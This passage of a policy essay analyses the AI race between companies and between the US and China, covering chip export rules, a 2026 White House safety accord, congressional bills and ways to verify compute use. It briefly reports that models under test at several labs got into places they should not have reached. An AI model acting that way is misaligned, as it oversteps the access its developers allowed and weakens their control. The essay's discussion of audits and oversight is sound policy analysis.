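These delays are real sacrifices, and they are evidence against the claim that competition reduces safety efforts to nothing. But they are short for a man who thinks the danger may be six months away. One explanation is that he expects rivals to continue regardless, so a longer delay would achieve little. Another is commercial, since Anthropic sells largely to businesses that value reliability and was preparing to sell shares, with a leaked prospectus that described how it could reach a valuation above $2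 trillion. According to Basu, Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Winning, in Washington and Beijing

American officials have given very different accounts of what losing to China would mean. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If he meant it, he considers losing to China almost as bad as an AI disaster, which is an enmity close to 1. Three months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that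 the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

*Winning the Race*, the White House plan of July 2025, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These stakes are more ordinary than those of a total war, since a country that comes second loses sales and influence but can still trade with the winner. The plan also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

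Three days after that plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's government does want to lead, and in 2017 it set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its largest recent program, "AI Plus", aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices, with a target of 90% adoption for some kinds of AI product by 2030. Since 2023 China has also required companies to register many public chatbots and have them assessed before launch. A government that thought it might be conquered if it fell a few months behind would be unlikely to delay its own developers in this way.

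Other motives could explain both countries' language. As the follower in the race, China gains most from sharing, so it has reason to recommend cooperation whatever it intends. Its registration rules are in large part a tool of censorship. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of a race is also a political tool in the United States. Spending and trade decisions are better evidence of what each country intends, because they cost money.

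### Chips

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, at some cost to its own chip companies. But in December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A president who thought a Chinese success nearly as bad as a disaster would not trade chips that could help China succeed for a share of the revenue. Supporters of the sales also made a strategic argument, that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones.

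The policy has since tightened. Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind the best closed models. If each major release still arrived 64 days behind, but came every twelve months instead of every six, Moonshot's average lag would grow from about five months to about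 eight.

The US government is restricting the rental of chips to slow a rival down, even though its own companies lose some sales. A government with high enmity would do this, but so would one that only wanted to keep advanced chips from a potential enemy's armed forces, as the United States did with other technology throughout the Cold War. The longer lead helps safety only if American developers use it for safety work, which the rule does not require. The rule also gives China another reason to make its own chips and to see the contest as hostile.

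Enforcement is imperfect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes December hearings at which members of Congress attacked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over chips that reportedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

### The White House accord

In 2008 Shulman doubted that any president who understood brain emulation would leave it to a private firm. In June 2026 Trump issued an order allowing national security agencies to examine the most cyber-capable models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could decline the review, and the government gained no power to block a launch.

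The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got into places they should not have reached. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

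1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects them to keep racing as fast as before. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

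The administration followed up by setting up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). In October the force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

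The accord gained deadlines in December. By the end of the month, each signatory is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

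Audits could still help if they let each company see that its rivals are being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can restrain themselves when each quickly learns what the other is doing. But under the accord, auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and no one is required to show them to a competitor. If an audit makes a company more careful, the five other signatories may not find out, and neither may Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers, who did not sign.

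Shulman would probably not expect a government to act this way if it believed that whoever got there first would dominate the world. Trump may not believe in a decisive lead, or he may believe in one and think that private companies will gain it fastest if left alone. He promised on the day of the accord not to "stifle" the technology. Both beliefs lead to the same light-touch policy, except when a company wants to sell something that would help China catch up. The history of chip exports suggests that the administration has not settled on either belief.

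### The bills before Congress

A rule with penalties would change the payoffs. In the two-speed example with maximum enmity, a fine of 5% of the prize was enough to make restraint a developer's best choice when the competition also showed restraint. If the prize is a company worth $2 trillion, that fine is $100 billion. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break their published safety policies. So the fines alone can hardly matter to a company near the front of the race, although bad publicity and lawsuits may add to the deterrent. A company would find it much harder to treat a regulator's power to stop a release as a business expense.

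Three bills before Congress would create that power. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over releases | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one | Yes |
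| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None directly |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in the models. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the computing power and other resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The tests would cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could not avoid them by keeping its best system private. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which addresses the premise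 that a racer bears only part of the danger.

The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. In the scenario that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, the whole critical period of development lasts 18 months. The draft also has only one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, though the other two bills have none.

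A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its safety policy is. A developer that holds back on safety only because it fears careless rivals should welcome a strict law that binds them all. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei's November essay proposes principles for legislation, and he wants laws to slow the leading developers. But in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He thought Anthropic had put business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic may instead have thought that only a weak bill could pass, but stronger bills appeared within two months, which makes this explanation less persuasive.

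None of these laws would slow a laboratory in China, so a government that shares Vance's fear would see a strict American law as holding back alone, which is the worst position in the payoff tables when enmity is high. But the same law could do most of what a treaty would among companies that mainly compete with one another for American customers.

### Talks with China, and how to check a promise

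The American and Chinese governments have agreed on some points. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

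The nuclear statement does not provide for inspections, but it hardly needs them. Neither leader would gain much by letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so each can expect the other to keep the promise out of self-interest. By contrast, when enmity is high, each side would gain by breaking a promise to develop AI slowly.

Inspectors would probably start with chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, in data centres too big to hide, and few factories can make the most advanced kind. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records.

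The sample could be small. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them (1%) for forbidden training, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was misused. This assumes that the chips' own records are reliable. The method fails if the country has undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory to the data centre. The Megaspeed affair suggests how hard that is, even for a government that controls the exports.

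A limit on speed would be harder to check than a limit on the size of training runs. Better methods let a developer get more from the same chips, so inspectors would need to test the most advanced unreleased models. Each country would worry that the inspectors might steal its methods or find military secrets. American companies have started to let outsiders look at such models, but an auditor that an American company chooses and that reports to its board would not reassure the Chinese government. An agreement would need inspectors whom both governments accept, or tests that each can run on the other's models without learning how those models work.
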